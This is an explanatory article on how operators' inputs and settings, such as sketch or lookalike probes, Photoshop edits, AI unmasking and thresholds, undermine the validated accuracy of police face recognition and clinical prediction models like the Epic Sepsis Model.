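# How operators' inputs and settings undo an AI system's validated accuracy

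## What a validated accuracy figure covers

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that match faces, read scans or predict illness usually come with an accuracy figure. Developers or outside testers obtain it by running the system on cases whose true answers they know and counting how often it gets them right. Police forces, forensic laboratories and hospitals rely on these figures to choose a system and decide how far to trust its output. Each test is run with particular kinds of input, settings, and human steps before and after the model runs. These are the system's validated conditions. In daily use, the operator (the person who prepares the input, runs the system and reads its output) may submit something quite unlike the test material. The system will usually return an answer anyway, but the measured accuracy no longer applies to that answer.

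An accuracy figure therefore applies to a particular model, tested on a particular kind of input, at particular settings and with particular human steps. People tend to drop these conditions when they repeat the figure. In December 2025 the UK Home Office published a *Summary* (2025) of tests on the face search software in the Police National Database, where officers can search about 19 million custody photographs. It wrote that the software would return a match in over 99% of searches if the person sought was in the database. It did not mention there that the test photographs were in focus and showed the whole face, as the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes them. Police typically submit images from CCTV, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media.

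The same model's accuracy can change substantially with the test. *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (Norman, Agarwal and Farid, 2023) tested two popular face models, FaceNet and ArcFace, for which earlier tests had reported accuracies of 95% to 99%. The models had a harder task this time, picking the right face from a lineup of six in which the five wrong faces were the closest lookalikes in the dataset. On real photographs, FaceNet was right 73.1% of the time and ArcFace 82.7%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. On computer-generated faces, FaceNet's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 94.9% when less similar faces replaced the closest lookalikes. Both models are now dated, and current ones would do better, but any face model is more accurate when the wrong faces look less like the right one.

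*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that the term "validated" is ill defined and that readers may mistake it for approval for clinical use. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue that a validation study shows only how a model performed in one place, during one period and for one group of patients.

### From photograph to candidate list

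A face search compares a probe image, the picture of an unknown person, with a gallery, a database of known faces. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes the steps. A detector finds the face in the probe image, straightens and crops it, and shrinks it to a square, often only 112 pixels on a side. A neural network then turns the pixels into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person and very different for pictures of different people. The software compares the probe's embedding with those in the gallery, gives each comparison a similarity score, and ranks the results. The operator then reviews the top results, called the candidate list.

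A similarity score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person. Each vendor has its own scale. Many run from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, but the National Academies also list one from 0 to 19,000 and another from 2 to 3, and no standard defines a strong score. A low score can mean that the pictures show different people, or that they show the same person but one is badly blurred.

Operators or their managers can usually adjust two things, the number of candidates the software returns and the match threshold, the similarity score below which it returns nobody. Testers then need two measures of accuracy, because the person in the probe image may or may not be in the gallery. A mated search looks for someone who is there, and a non-mated search for someone who is not. The international testing standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting*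 (2021), defines the measures along these lines:

- The true positive identification rate, TPIR(N, R, T), is the share of mated searches that return the right person, given a gallery of N entries, a list of at most R candidates and a threshold T.
- The false positive identification rate, FPIR(N, T), is the share of non-mated searches that return anyone at all above the threshold.

The notation records some of the test conditions, but not the kind of photograph used. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a TPIR(180000, 1, 3500) of 100% and an FPIR(180000, 3500) of 0% for software that the Home Office plans to use. With about 180,000 gallery images and a threshold of 3,500, all 3,513 mated searches ranked the right person first, and none of the 3,914 non-mated searches returned anybody. The probe images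 had about 200 pixels between the eyes and showed 401 volunteers recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. For some image types, the photographer took another picture if the first was blurred or the subject had blinked. The laboratory noted that scores shift with image quality, so a threshold that works perfectly on these pictures may need retuning for others.

Criminal investigators commonly set no threshold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) considers thresholds suited to automated uses such as aircraft boarding, where false positives must be rare and staff seldom step in. Without a threshold, a police search returns candidates even when the person is not in the gallery, in which case every candidate is wrong. ISO/IEC notes that FPIR is not a meaningful measure for searches without a threshold. The accuracy of the whole procedure then depends on the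 human reviewer as well as the software, which is one reason police forces treat a possible match as an investigative lead that officers are supposed to corroborate before they act on it.

### From patient record to alert

A clinical risk score follows a similar path. A model computes a number from a patient's record, and a clinician decides whether to act on it. The Epic Sepsis Model, which is widely deployed, predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested its second version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Every 15 minutes the model computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, and a score above the hospital's chosen threshold triggers an alert.

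Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. Wong and colleagues fixed sensitivity at 60% and found that the threshold score needed to reach it ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, although each had tuned the model on its own past patients. Specificity at those thresholds ranged from 83% to 96%. A hospital that needed a threshold of 14 but used another hospital's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

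The figures also leave some patients out. On the developer's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour when no blood count was available, because such scores vary too much. This excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis encounters, depending on the site. The unit of counting also changes the result. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports the same model's area under the curve, which is roughly the chance that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case (0.5 is no better than chance). It was 0.86 counted once per hospital stay and 0.62 counted per prediction, and the lower figure is closer to what a nurse responding to individual alerts would experience.

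### How operators leave the validated conditions

Operators depart from the tested conditions by replacing the input, editing it, changing the settings, or changing the human steps before and after the model.

In a face search, replacement means submitting a substitute image, such as an artist's sketch or a photograph of a lookalike. New York detectives once searched with a picture of the actor Woody Harrelson because their suspect resembled him. In such a search, the software may work correctly and find the people in the gallery who look most like Harrelson. Editing means altering part of a picture of the right person, for example by painting in a chin that the camera missed. The embedding then reflects both the painted and the photographed pixels.

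Changing a system's settings can change its accuracy even when the software and input stay the same. On the Idemia test photographs, the National Physical Laboratory found that lowering the threshold from 3,500 to 2,010 would let 5% of non-mated searches (searches for people not in the database) return a match, while raising it to 7,727 would lower the true positive identification rate (TPIR) to 95%.

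The human steps are easier to overlook. Before the model runs, somebody decides whether to retake a blurred photograph, how soon to order a blood test, or how to fill in a field on a form. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours in which about 20% of the variation in recorded hormone therapy was due to which clinician did the assessment. After the model runs, somebody reviews the output. The Home Office requires a trained operator and then an investigating officer to check any match from the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm alone and put the effect of that review outside its scope, so its figures don't reflect how careful or hurried the reviewers are.

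A validated accuracy figure depends on the inputs in use matching those in the test, so a departure can matter even when it doesn't reduce the quality of the input. Van Calster and colleagues point out that taking measurements under a stricter protocol than the one used for the model's development data can lower its performance. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* also reports a substantial effect on performance when clinics measured a model's inputs differently from the validation study.

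Two other problems resemble these departures but need different remedies. One is deliberate attack, such as wearing a silicone mask to fool the camera. ISO/IEC leaves such attacks outside its performance tests. The operator, by contrast, is authorized to use the system and wants the correct answer. Attack detectors check for masks, printed photographs and tablet screens at the moment of capture, so they don't catch the error when a detective uploads a good portrait of the wrong man.

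Gradual change in the population served can also make a model less accurate. EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, is a well-documented example. Over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. This did not require anyone to misuse the model. Patients got older, care improved, and surgeons may have grown more willing to operate. Such drift builds up over years and shows in the averages, so a hospital can catch it by comparing predictions with outcomes. When an operator departs from the validated inputs or settings, the effect can begin suddenly and make results much worse for some cases while the rest stay as accurate as before.

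### What a mixture of searches does to the real rate

Some simple arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows the size of the problem. Suppose that a system finds the right person in 99% of proper searches, those within its validated conditions, and in 5% of improper ones. All the searches are mated. If a fifth of them are improper, the real rate is

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 5% = 80.2%.

The published 99% figure remains true of the searches it describes. Out of 1,000 searches, the 800 proper ones find 792 people and the 200 improper ones find 10. Of the 198 failures, 190 come from improper searches. A better model that raised accuracy on proper searches from 99% to 99.9% would lift the overall rate only from 80.2% to 80.9%, while halving the share of improper searches would lift it to 89.6%.

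The 80.2% average is also a poor guide to any single case. An officer's candidate list comes from a search that is either 99% or 5% accurate, and the officer needs to know which.

Finding the person sought in 5% of searches is better than not finding them at all, and people often turn to a sketch or a lookalike only when they have no usable photograph. But without a match threshold, the other 95% of those searches also produce candidate lists, and everyone on them is the wrong person. TPIR does not measure the harm to whichever innocent candidate looks most convincing to the reviewer.

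### Why the loss goes unnoticed

In practice, hardly anyone can do this calculation, because they know neither the share of improper searches nor how often those succeed. This is partly because drawn and photographed faces produce output in the same form: the network reduces both to embeddings of the same length, the scores fall on the same scale, and a search without a threshold fills the list either way. A high score does not prove that the match is correct, either. The National Academies describe a trial in which testers put a photograph of one of two adult sisters among 12 million unrelated faces and searched with a photograph of the other. Every algorithm returned the sister as the most similar person, with a score above those that unrelated people produce.

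Records often do not show how an input was produced. If a log keeps only the submitted file, the time and the user's name, a search with a retouched face looks like any other, and the original picture may exist only in the detective's own case folder. A patient's chart may likewise hold a value with no note of how it was obtained. The Home Office puts face searches of the Police National Database at around 25,000 a month, a total that does not separate clear photographs from poor ones.

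Testers also know the true answer in advance, which operators seldom learn. When no candidate looks right, the police cannot tell whether the software missed the person or the person was never in the gallery. Hospitals can usually learn from later records who developed sepsis, and Wong and colleagues used those records to score the model. But acting on a prediction can hide whether it was right because, as Van Calster and colleagues put it, "we never observe what could have happened without intervention." If a clinician responds to a high score and prevents the illness, the chart shows a patient who never fell ill, just as it would after a false alarm.

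An operational evaluation, as ISO/IEC defines it, measures a system in its actual setting and on the people it serves, so it could capture real practice. The National Physical Laboratory's tests were technology evaluations, which run an algorithm on a stored collection of images. An operational evaluation of police face search would have to include the sketches and retouched photographs that officers submit, and someone would have to establish independently who was in each picture.

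## Searching for a face with a sketch, a composite or a lookalike

The New York search with Woody Harrelson's photograph began after a security camera in a CVS pharmacy recorded someone reportedly stealing beer on 28 April 2017. The suspect's face was partly hidden and the picture was badly pixelated, so the police department's face search returned no useful candidates. A detective in the Facial Identification Section, the unit that runs these searches, thought the suspect looked like Harrelson. The detectives found sharp photographs of the actor through Google, searched with those instead, and picked a candidate they believed was the person in the store. They sent the result to the investigating officers, and police eventually arrested someone for petit larceny. The same unit used a photograph of a New York Knicks basketball player to look for a man wanted for an assault in Brooklyn.

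Police also search with substitute images, such as forensic sketches, which an artist draws from a witness's description, and composites, which a witness builds on a computer, usually with an operator's help. In Britain people often call composites photofits or e-fits.

### What the software compares

A search with Harrelson's photograph ranks mugshots by their similarity to Harrelson, so anyone who looks more like him than the suspect does would rank above the suspect. If that were true of one person in 10,000, about 100 people in a gallery of a million would rank higher. A more accurate model may make this worse, because developers train face models to give different people low scores however alike they look.

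Two people who both resemble a third person also tend to resemble each other less than they resemble that person. Many face models score two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical embeddings and usually near 0 for unrelated faces. For AdaFace, a widely used research model, *IdentiFace* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a score of about 0.385 separates pictures of the same person from pictures of different people. If the suspect and a candidate each score 0.3 against Harrelson and differ from him in unrelated ways, their expected score against each other is only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They could still be the same person, but their scores against Harrelson are poor evidence of it.

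A sketch introduces other kinds of error, because the witness has to remember and describe the face, and the artist has to draw someone they have never seen. If the witness cannot recall the jaw, the artist still has to draw one. If the witness mentions "bug eyes", the artist has to decide how far they should bulge. The guessed jaw contributes to the embedding along with the features the witness remembered well, so people in the gallery who happen to have that jaw move up the list.

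Human review is also harder after a sketch search. The New York detectives could compare each candidate with the original poor-quality still from the store, but a reviewer working from a sketch usually has no photograph of the person sought. A candidate whose face matches the artist's mistakes will score well in the software and look convincing to the reviewer, and comparing the face with the sketch more carefully cannot reveal those mistakes.

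### Early tests with sketches

Klum, Han and colleagues measured how often such searches succeed in *Sketch Based Face Recognition* (2013). They searched a gallery of 10,000 faces with FaceVACS, a commercial matcher made by Cognitec, and counted a search as successful if the right person appeared anywhere in the top 200. They chose 200 because officers look through many candidates. FaceVACS succeeded in 4.1% of searches with forensic sketches and 6.7% with composites. Picking 200 faces at random would include the right person 2% of the time.

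These rates make each candidate a very weak lead. A thousand composite searches would produce 200,000 candidates, of whom 67 would be the right person, or about one in 3,000. That assumes the person sought is always in the gallery, as in the test.

A year later NIST got better results on what looks like a harder task. It searched 640,000 mugshots and counted a search as successful only if the right person was among the top 50 candidates, which would happen by chance less than 0.01% of the time. The five best algorithms succeeded in 18.5% to 26.7% of searches.

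The likely reason is that NIST's artist drew each sketch while looking at the mugshot. These sketches, which researchers call viewed sketches, contain the artist's errors but none from a witness's memory or description. NIST therefore described its figures as probably a "best case" upper bound on accuracy, and still concluded that sketch searches mostly fail. The two tests also used different algorithms, so the gap between their results does not measure exactly how much the witness's errors reduced accuracy.

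### Matchers trained on sketches

Both tests are more than a decade old, and neither used a matcher designed for drawings. In *FaceSketchID System*, Klum, Klare and Jain (2014) built a matcher for composites that combines an algorithm for comparing whole faces with another for comparing their parts. They wanted a faster alternative to publishing a composite and waiting for tips. They noted that researchers had made substantial progress with viewed composites but had done very little work on the composites police use.

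Real police sketches paired with photographs of the right person are still scarce, so in *CLIP4Sketch*, Jain, Grosz and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to make sketches in several styles from photographs of about 27,000 people. They trained AdaFace further on these sketches, then searched a gallery of 10,000 mugshots for 980 people, using sketches that humans had drawn or made with software. The further training raised the share of searches that ranked the right person first from 72% to 85%. With the match threshold set so that 2% of searches for people not in the gallery returned someone, it raised the true positive identification rate (TPIR) from 49% to 67%.

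These figures are far higher than those of 2013, but 796 of the 980 people came from a collection of artistic sketches, which tend to follow the real face closely. Jain and colleagues also reported results for each collection. The table gives the share of true pairs the model accepted when its threshold was set to accept one false pair in 1,000.

| Pictures compared with photographs | AdaFace before sketch training | AdaFace after sketch training |
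|---|---|---|
| Artistic sketches (796 people) | 66.1% | 85.9% |
| A set that includes forensic sketches (72 people) | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| Computer-made sketches (112 people) | 14.4% | 20.8% |
| Ordinary photographs | 94.1% | 35.1% |

The three-point gain on the set that includes forensic sketches amounts to about two people out of 72. It is also smaller than the variation between training runs. With three quarters of the artificial data, the average result on this set was 60.5%, give or take 5.4 points. The training method probably explains the small gain. The generator worked from the outlines and the embedding of the real photograph, so its sketches preserved the person's true features. AdaFace could learn from them how drawings differ from photographs, but not how witnesses misremember faces. Jain and colleagues suggest that more training data may not be enough to close the gap.

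The last row of the table shows that the model became much worse at matching photographs after it was trained on sketches. A police force that wanted to use it would have to keep a separate model for ordinary searches, and operators would have to specify whether each probe image was a drawing.

### Generating a face and searching in a loop

Liu and colleagues propose a system that lets the witness revise the picture between searches. The witness supplies a rough sketch and a written description, and the police add a blurred camera image if they have one. An image generator turns these into a photorealistic face. The system searches a database with that face and shows the witness the generated picture beside the closest real person. The witness can then stop, change one part of the picture, or undo the latest change. Each new picture leads to another search.

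The researchers first tested this on a large scale with simulated witnesses, deriving every input from a photograph of the person sought. They shrank the photograph to 8 by 8 pixels to make the blurred image, used one program to turn it into a rough sketch, and had an AI model write the description. The simulated witness undid any revision that made the generated face less similar to the photograph, unless the search found the right person. With these advantages, the better of two versions matched the right person in 84% of cases on one dataset and 85% on another. Without the revisions, it did so in 66% and 70%.

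The sketch accounted for much of this success. A simpler generator matched the right person about 1% of the time when it was given the description and the blurred image but no sketch. With the description and the sketch but no blurred image, it reached 53% on one dataset and 44% on the other. A real witness can't trace a sketch from the offender's photograph or check each revision against that photograph.

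A second test used eight human volunteers, who looked for six people in a database of about 18,000 celebrity pictures plus the researchers' own samples. The volunteers succeeded in 20 of 24 attempts, each limited to 20 minutes. But they could see the true photograph while they worked, so this was a best case, like NIST's test. An attempt also ended as soon as the system found the right person, whereas in a real investigation nobody could be certain that the match was right. The four failures involved two of the six people, and for each of those two the search kept returning the same wrong face.

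Both tests searched only for people who were in the database. Liu and colleagues intend the retrieved face to guide further changes to the picture, so if the person sought is missing from the database, the witness revises the picture while looking at an innocent stranger. Using the retrieved face this way is safe when the true photograph is available for comparison, but a witness working from memory might gradually confuse the stranger with the offender. Testing for this would require witnesses who had seen a face only briefly and some searches in which that person was absent from the database.

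### Current police practice

In 2019 at least half a dozen US police departments allowed face searches with sketches. The sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, told its officers they could use suspect sketches and even forensic busts, which are sculpted heads. In Britain, Staffordshire Police told Mark Wilding, a journalist reporting for the investigative outlet Liberty Investigates, that it had searched with composites (Wilding, 2026, *The rise of facial recognition policing*). An academic who helped develop the composite system told Wilding that researchers were still studying whether such searches could work, and that for now "the recognition rates are very poor." Liberty (2026), the campaign group that owns the outlet, called the searches reckless.

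Other British forces may do the same. The College of Policing's *Facial recognition to identify suspects of knife enabled robbery* (2025) describes how West Yorkshire detectives search the Police National Database with CCTV stills, and adds that "e-fits are used when there is no available CCTV footage." This could mean that the detectives search with e-fits or only that they circulate them. The force's software rejects low-quality images, but this check might not stop a composite, which can be sharp, evenly lit and facing forward.

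The Police National Database uses a newer Cognitec product than the one tested in 2013, according to the National Physical Laboratory, so the success rates from that test may not apply to it. The Home Office's figure of over 99% doesn't apply either, because it comes from tests on clear photographs. A parliamentary question in April 2026 was about what guidance covers the quality of composites in these searches. In reply, the minister cited general guidance on facial images and the requirement to review and corroborate matches, but mentioned no rule specific to composites (Jones, 2026, *Police: Biometrics*).

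Composites have a good record at what psychologists designed them to do, which is to prompt recognition by people who already know the offender. *'Co-evolving' a new way to catch criminals* (Frowd, Skelton and colleagues, 2025) describes two decades of work on EvoFIT, a system in which witnesses repeatedly choose the faces that look most like the one they remember. In laboratory tests, people familiar with the face correctly named about 5% of the early composites and about 50% of later ones. In a police trial in Lancashire, 20% of composites led directly to the identification of a suspect. In a later trial in Humberside, 60% did, with convictions in 29% of those cases.

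Those numbers come from the system's developers, but they show that a composite can be useful even if face search software cannot match it. A neighbour or colleague has seen the person many times, from many angles, and may recognize a face from a few well-remembered features. The software can only compare the composite with one or a few custody photographs. A good naming rate among acquaintances therefore does not validate using the same composite as a probe image.

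*Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects* (2025) reports that police in Goodyear, Arizona, have used ChatGPT since April 2025 to turn witnesses' accounts into images that look like photographs. An officer adjusts the image while the witness watches, and the department then publishes it. The first image, in an attempted kidnapping case, brought in many tips, but that case and a later shooting case were both still open in December 2025.

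Goodyear police published these pictures to attract tips, not for face searches. If someone submitted one to a face search, its realism could be misleading. The generator has to fill in skin, shadows and the exact shape of every feature, including features the witness never mentioned. The witness approves the finished picture but may not be able to tell which of these details are wrong.

In January 2024 Wired reported that a California detective had asked for a face search using a picture made without a witness's description, which the company Parabon NanoLabs had predicted from crime scene DNA. Genes influence colouring and face shape, but DNA does not record weight, scars or hairstyle, so much of what distinguishes one face from another has to come from averages or guesses. Such a picture may fit many people in a large gallery about equally well.

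### Whether it helps that results are only leads

Police forces defend these searches by saying that a match is only an investigative lead. They can also point out that vendors offered the feature. Cognitec promoted its software for identifying people in "crime scene photos, video stills and sketches." Vigilant Solutions marketed tools for turning an artist's drawing into a probe image, and Amazon used an Oregon sheriff's sketch search as a "Real World Example" in a presentation.

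Cognitec's own matcher found the right person in only 4.1% to 6.7% of searches in 2013, although an officer who saw the feature advertised could reasonably have concluded that sketch searches work. Some police users had also discovered the problem themselves. The Los Angeles County sheriff's guide told operators to use a photograph of a real person because composite drawings would have "marginal success." A New York detective said in 2018 that his unit had tried sketches and that they "do not work." The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, doubted that sketch searches would succeed but continued to allow them.

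The argument about leads has more merit, because detectives routinely follow up weak leads. Its strength depends on how well officers can rule out the wrong candidates. In the California case the police had the offender's DNA, so they could have tested any candidate directly, though this would have meant taking a sample from someone who might be innocent. In a Blackpool case that Frowd and colleagues describe, two people named the face in an EvoFIT composite, and officers then found the victim's stolen property at the suspect's home.

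Often, though, the next step is to show the candidate to the witness who described the face. New York's rules required additional investigative steps before an arrest but did not specify how many, or whether they had to be independent of the face search. After a sketch search, asking the witness is a poor test because the software selected the candidate for resembling a sketch based on that witness's memory. If the witness remembered the jaw wrongly, the search will tend to return people with that jaw, and the witness may then recognize one of them for the same reason. Both results rest on the same memory, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. A fingerprint or a phone record is a better check because it does not depend on what the person looks like.

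## Editing a photograph before the search

Detectives who have a poor photograph of a suspect may edit it rather than search with someone else's face. New York police training material from around 2018 describes several such edits, mostly made in Photoshop. If the suspect's mouth was open, a detective could cover it with a closed one. In one example, detectives searched Google for a black male model and pasted his lips onto the suspect. They also replaced eyes that were closed or turned aside. A search with one picture of a suspect looking sideways produced no leads, but after a detective pasted in eyes that faced the camera, the search returned a possible match.

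Other edits filled in parts of the face that the camera had missed. Detectives copied the visible half of a face, flipped it and blended the two halves together. They made a left cheek and an entire chin with Photoshop's clone stamp, a tool that copies pixels from one part of an image to another. They turned faces toward the camera with 3D modelling software, which estimated the missing parts from the visible features and the measurements of an average face. Detectives also merged photographs of two similar-looking people into one "virtual probe" in the hope of finding one of them. For one such probe, a detective copied the head of someone from an earlier case because the hairline and forehead resembled the suspect's.

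### How an edit affects the score

Neither the embedding nor the similarity score records which pixels came from the camera. If the original shows 60% of a face and a detective fills in the rest, including the chin, a candidate can still score 95 out of 100. Some of that score may come from a resemblance to the added chin, but an operator can't tell how much from the score alone. The operator could get some idea by repeating the search with different chins and seeing which candidates disappear.

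A merged probe can match two people at once. Suppose a model places the merged face halfway between two unrelated people. Its cosine similarity with each is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, far above the 0.385 threshold that separates same-person from different-person pairs for AdaFace. Both people would look like strong matches, although at most one is the person sought. In a guide for defence lawyers, Garvie (2023) wrote that editing affects accuracy "in unpredictable ways" and that a match may reflect the edits more than the suspect's face.

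Editing cannot add information about who is in a picture unless the editor has another source, such as a second frame from the same camera. Information theory expresses this as the data processing inequality. Let X be the person's identity, Y the original photograph and Z an edited version made from Y alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. An AI tool can draw on millions of training faces to choose a likely chin, but its choice reveals nothing new about this person's chin.

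Editing can still improve a search, because face models do not use all the information in a picture. They work best on pictures like their training photographs, most of which show the face from the front. Making a picture more like those photographs may help the model use more of the information in it, but the edit may also destroy or falsify some of that information, and only a test can show which effect is larger.

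Vigilant Solutions' *Facial Recognition*, a white paper promoting the company's editing tools, describes an edit that seems to have helped. A probe image with closed eyes returned mostly candidates whose eyes were also closed or half closed. After an analyst pasted in another person's open eyes, the candidates had open eyes and the best one ranked first. The first search had evidently matched people partly on whether their eyes were closed, which doesn't help identify them, and the edit corrected that. The company wrote that the technique had returned candidates "hundreds – if not thousands – of times", but didn't say how many of them were the right person.

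### Turning faces toward the camera

Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, measured the effect of such corrections using 491,414 photographs of 10,575 people. As in their 2023 study with Agarwal, each lineup placed the right person among five close lookalikes.

They tried two tools for turning a face to the front. NextFace builds a 3D model of the face, while CFR-GAN is an image generator that also fills in covered parts. They then tried adding CodeFormer, which sharpens a face by rebuilding it from a learned set of high-quality facial details. They corrected all six pictures in the lineup but not the picture they were searching with. The table shows how often each face recognition model picked the right person.

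| Correction | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 73.0% |
| NextFace | 43.4% | 25.0% |
| NextFace, then CodeFormer | 56.6% | 46.4% |
| CFR-GAN | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| CFR-GAN, then CodeFormer | 77.8% | 68.7% |
| CFR-GAN, then CodeFormer, on selected lineups only | 92.8% | 84.4% |

Every correction lowered accuracy when the researchers applied it to all the lineups. NextFace sometimes warped faces, and CFR-GAN blurred the skin so that different people looked more alike. CodeFormer's effect depended on the face model. When applied after CFR-GAN, it raised FaceNet's accuracy by ten points but lowered ArcFace's by almost three. Police therefore can't assume that an edit will work with one vendor's software because it works with another's.

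These averages combine repairs with new errors. For FaceNet, CFR-GAN with CodeFormer repaired 42.1% of the lineups that had failed and spoiled 21.5% of those that had succeeded. Because far more lineups had succeeded, the overall result was a loss:

73.0% − (0.215 × 73.0%) + (0.421 × 27.0%) = 68.7%.

For ArcFace, the same correction fixed 31.9% of failures, and the overall accuracy of 77.8% implies that it turned about 17% of successes into failures. (Norman and Farid also write that 60% of successful lineups fail after correction, but overall accuracy would then be about 39%.) At rates of 31.9% and 17%, correction improves ArcFace's accuracy only if more than about a third of the lineups would fail without it.

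### Predicting which searches will fail

An operator who knew which searches would fail could edit only the photographs used in those searches. Norman and Farid therefore trained a classifier to predict failure from the photograph being searched. The classifier starts with 810 measurements of the photograph, of which 768 come from OpenCLIP, a general-purpose image model. The other 42 describe the lighting, contrast, noise, sharpness, texture and geometry of the face, including the angle of the head.

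Twenty smaller models then each estimate the chance of failure. Ten are tuned to raise few false alarms and ten to miss few failures. The classifier combines their estimates with a geometric mean and flags the picture if the result is high enough. A geometric mean gives more weight to low estimates than an ordinary average does. For example, the geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.3, while their ordinary average is 0.5. The classifier therefore flags fewer pictures, which the researchers wanted because a needless edit can spoil a good search. In the final test, 91.6% of the lineups it flagged had failed, and it caught 51.8% of all failures.

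Norman and Farid attribute ArcFace's 92.8% to this classifier, but their own figures don't support that. Repairing 31.9% of all failures gives 89.5% + (0.319 × 10.5%), or about 92.8%, so the figure appears to assume that someone edits every failed lineup and no others. They say explicitly that FaceNet's 84.4% depends on this assumption, which no operator could meet.

The classifier's actual benefit was much smaller, a net gain of 190 successful lineups in a test set of about 49,000, or 0.4 percentage points. The correction repaired 221 (7%) of the 3,178 failed lineups that the classifier correctly flagged, but it spoiled 31 of the 292 successful lineups that the classifier flagged by mistake. The repair rate may have been so low because the pictures that are easiest to flag also have the least information left to recover.

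Even this small gain might not carry over to police searches. The photographs came from the web and were mostly of celebrities, and the classifier would need retraining for any face model other than ArcFace. The right person was always in the lineup. In a police search, the person may not be in the gallery, in which case an edit can only change which strangers appear on the candidate list.

### Removing a mask

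In early 2026 a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota. People online asked the AI system Grok to remove the mask from a picture of the agent. Grok had no other information about the agent's face, so it generated a plausible lower half. The picture led people to misidentify the agent as Steve Grove, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. These people were amateurs, but a detective could submit such a picture to a face search just as easily.

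Cooper and Farid (2026) tested whether face recognition can match faces unmasked by AI to the right people. They collected photographs of 91 US senators wearing masks, had ChatGPT and Gemini reconstruct the covered features, and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. ArcFace gave the ChatGPT versions an average similarity of 0.41 and the Gemini versions 0.37. Two real photographs of the same person averaged 0.71, and photographs of different people of the same race and gender averaged 0.04.

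The researchers then set match thresholds for a range of false match rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts. The table shows the share of unmasked senators who failed to match their own portraits at each threshold. The last column shows how many innocent people an average search would return, calculated by multiplying the false match rate by 180,000, the size of the gallery in the British tests of Idemia's software.

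| False match rate | Missed by ArcFace | Missed by AdaFace | False candidates in a gallery of 180,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 6.3% | 1,800 |
| 0.1% | 17.3% | 13.7% | 180 |
| 0.01% | 28.6% | 23.1% | 18 |
| 0.001% | 40.7% | 33.8% | 1.8 |
| 0.0001% | 52.3% | 44.5% | 0.18 |

At the loosest threshold, ArcFace finds most of the senators but returns 1,800 other people with each one. At the strictest, only about one search in six would return an innocent person, but ArcFace would miss more than half of the senators. Even at that threshold, it missed fewer than one in 20,000 pairs of real photographs.

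Police often review a fixed number of candidates instead of setting a threshold. To reach the top 50 in a gallery of 180,000, the right person has to score higher than about 99.97% of the strangers. Judging by the table, an unmasked senator would reach the top 50 about three times in four. That is a far better rate than in the sketch searches of 2013 and 2014, but at least 49 of the 50 candidates would still be innocent.

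Results for an unknown suspect could well be worse. Cooper and Farid note that image generators may reconstruct public figures unusually well because their training data included many pictures of those people. The false match rates come from pairs of real photographs, and if generators tend to fill in an average-looking mouth and chin, an unmasked face may resemble more strangers than a real one does. The two strictest rates are extrapolations, because the 400 faces used to set the thresholds yield only about 10,000 pairs of the same race and gender.

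Cooper and Farid conclude that AI unmasking is unsuitable for biometric identification. They do not report how the masked photographs scored without reconstruction, so their results don't show whether unmasking made the matches better or worse. Some face models can match a masked face using the visible part alone, which avoids adding an invented chin.

Unmasking also gives a different face each time. When Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask the same senator 100 times, the scores against the official portrait ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. The strictest threshold works out at about 0.42, so the same photograph could match or not depending on the attempt. An operator could try several versions, but each new search gives more innocent people a chance to match.

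### Repairing blur and compression

In *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement Under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition*, Ugail, Alawar and colleagues (2025) report much better results for a different kind of edit. They took two photographs of each of 3,000 people and damaged one of each pair in seven ways, including blur, noise and heavy compression. They then restored the damaged versions with a diffusion model, an image generator that builds a picture by gradually removing noise. The accuracy of ArcFace, a face recognition model, rose from 29.1% to 84.5%. Dubai Police funded the work, and three of its forensic staff took part.

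Editing had much more room to improve results on these pictures than on those in Norman and Farid's lineups. ArcFace failed on most of the damaged pictures here, so there were few correct results that editing could ruin. ArcFace already recognized most of the faces in the lineups, so editing those could easily do more harm than good.

The artificial damage was also easier to undo than the damage in real footage. Ugail and colleagues started with good photographs and applied one kind of damage to each copy. Artificial blur spreads the light from each point over its neighbours by a fixed rule, which leaves much of the detail in a scrambled form that software can partly recover. Restoration raised accuracy on blurred pictures from 4.8% to 90.5%. Repeated compression and shrinking discard detail permanently, and pictures damaged in these ways had the lowest accuracy after restoration, at 52.4%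 and 71.4%.

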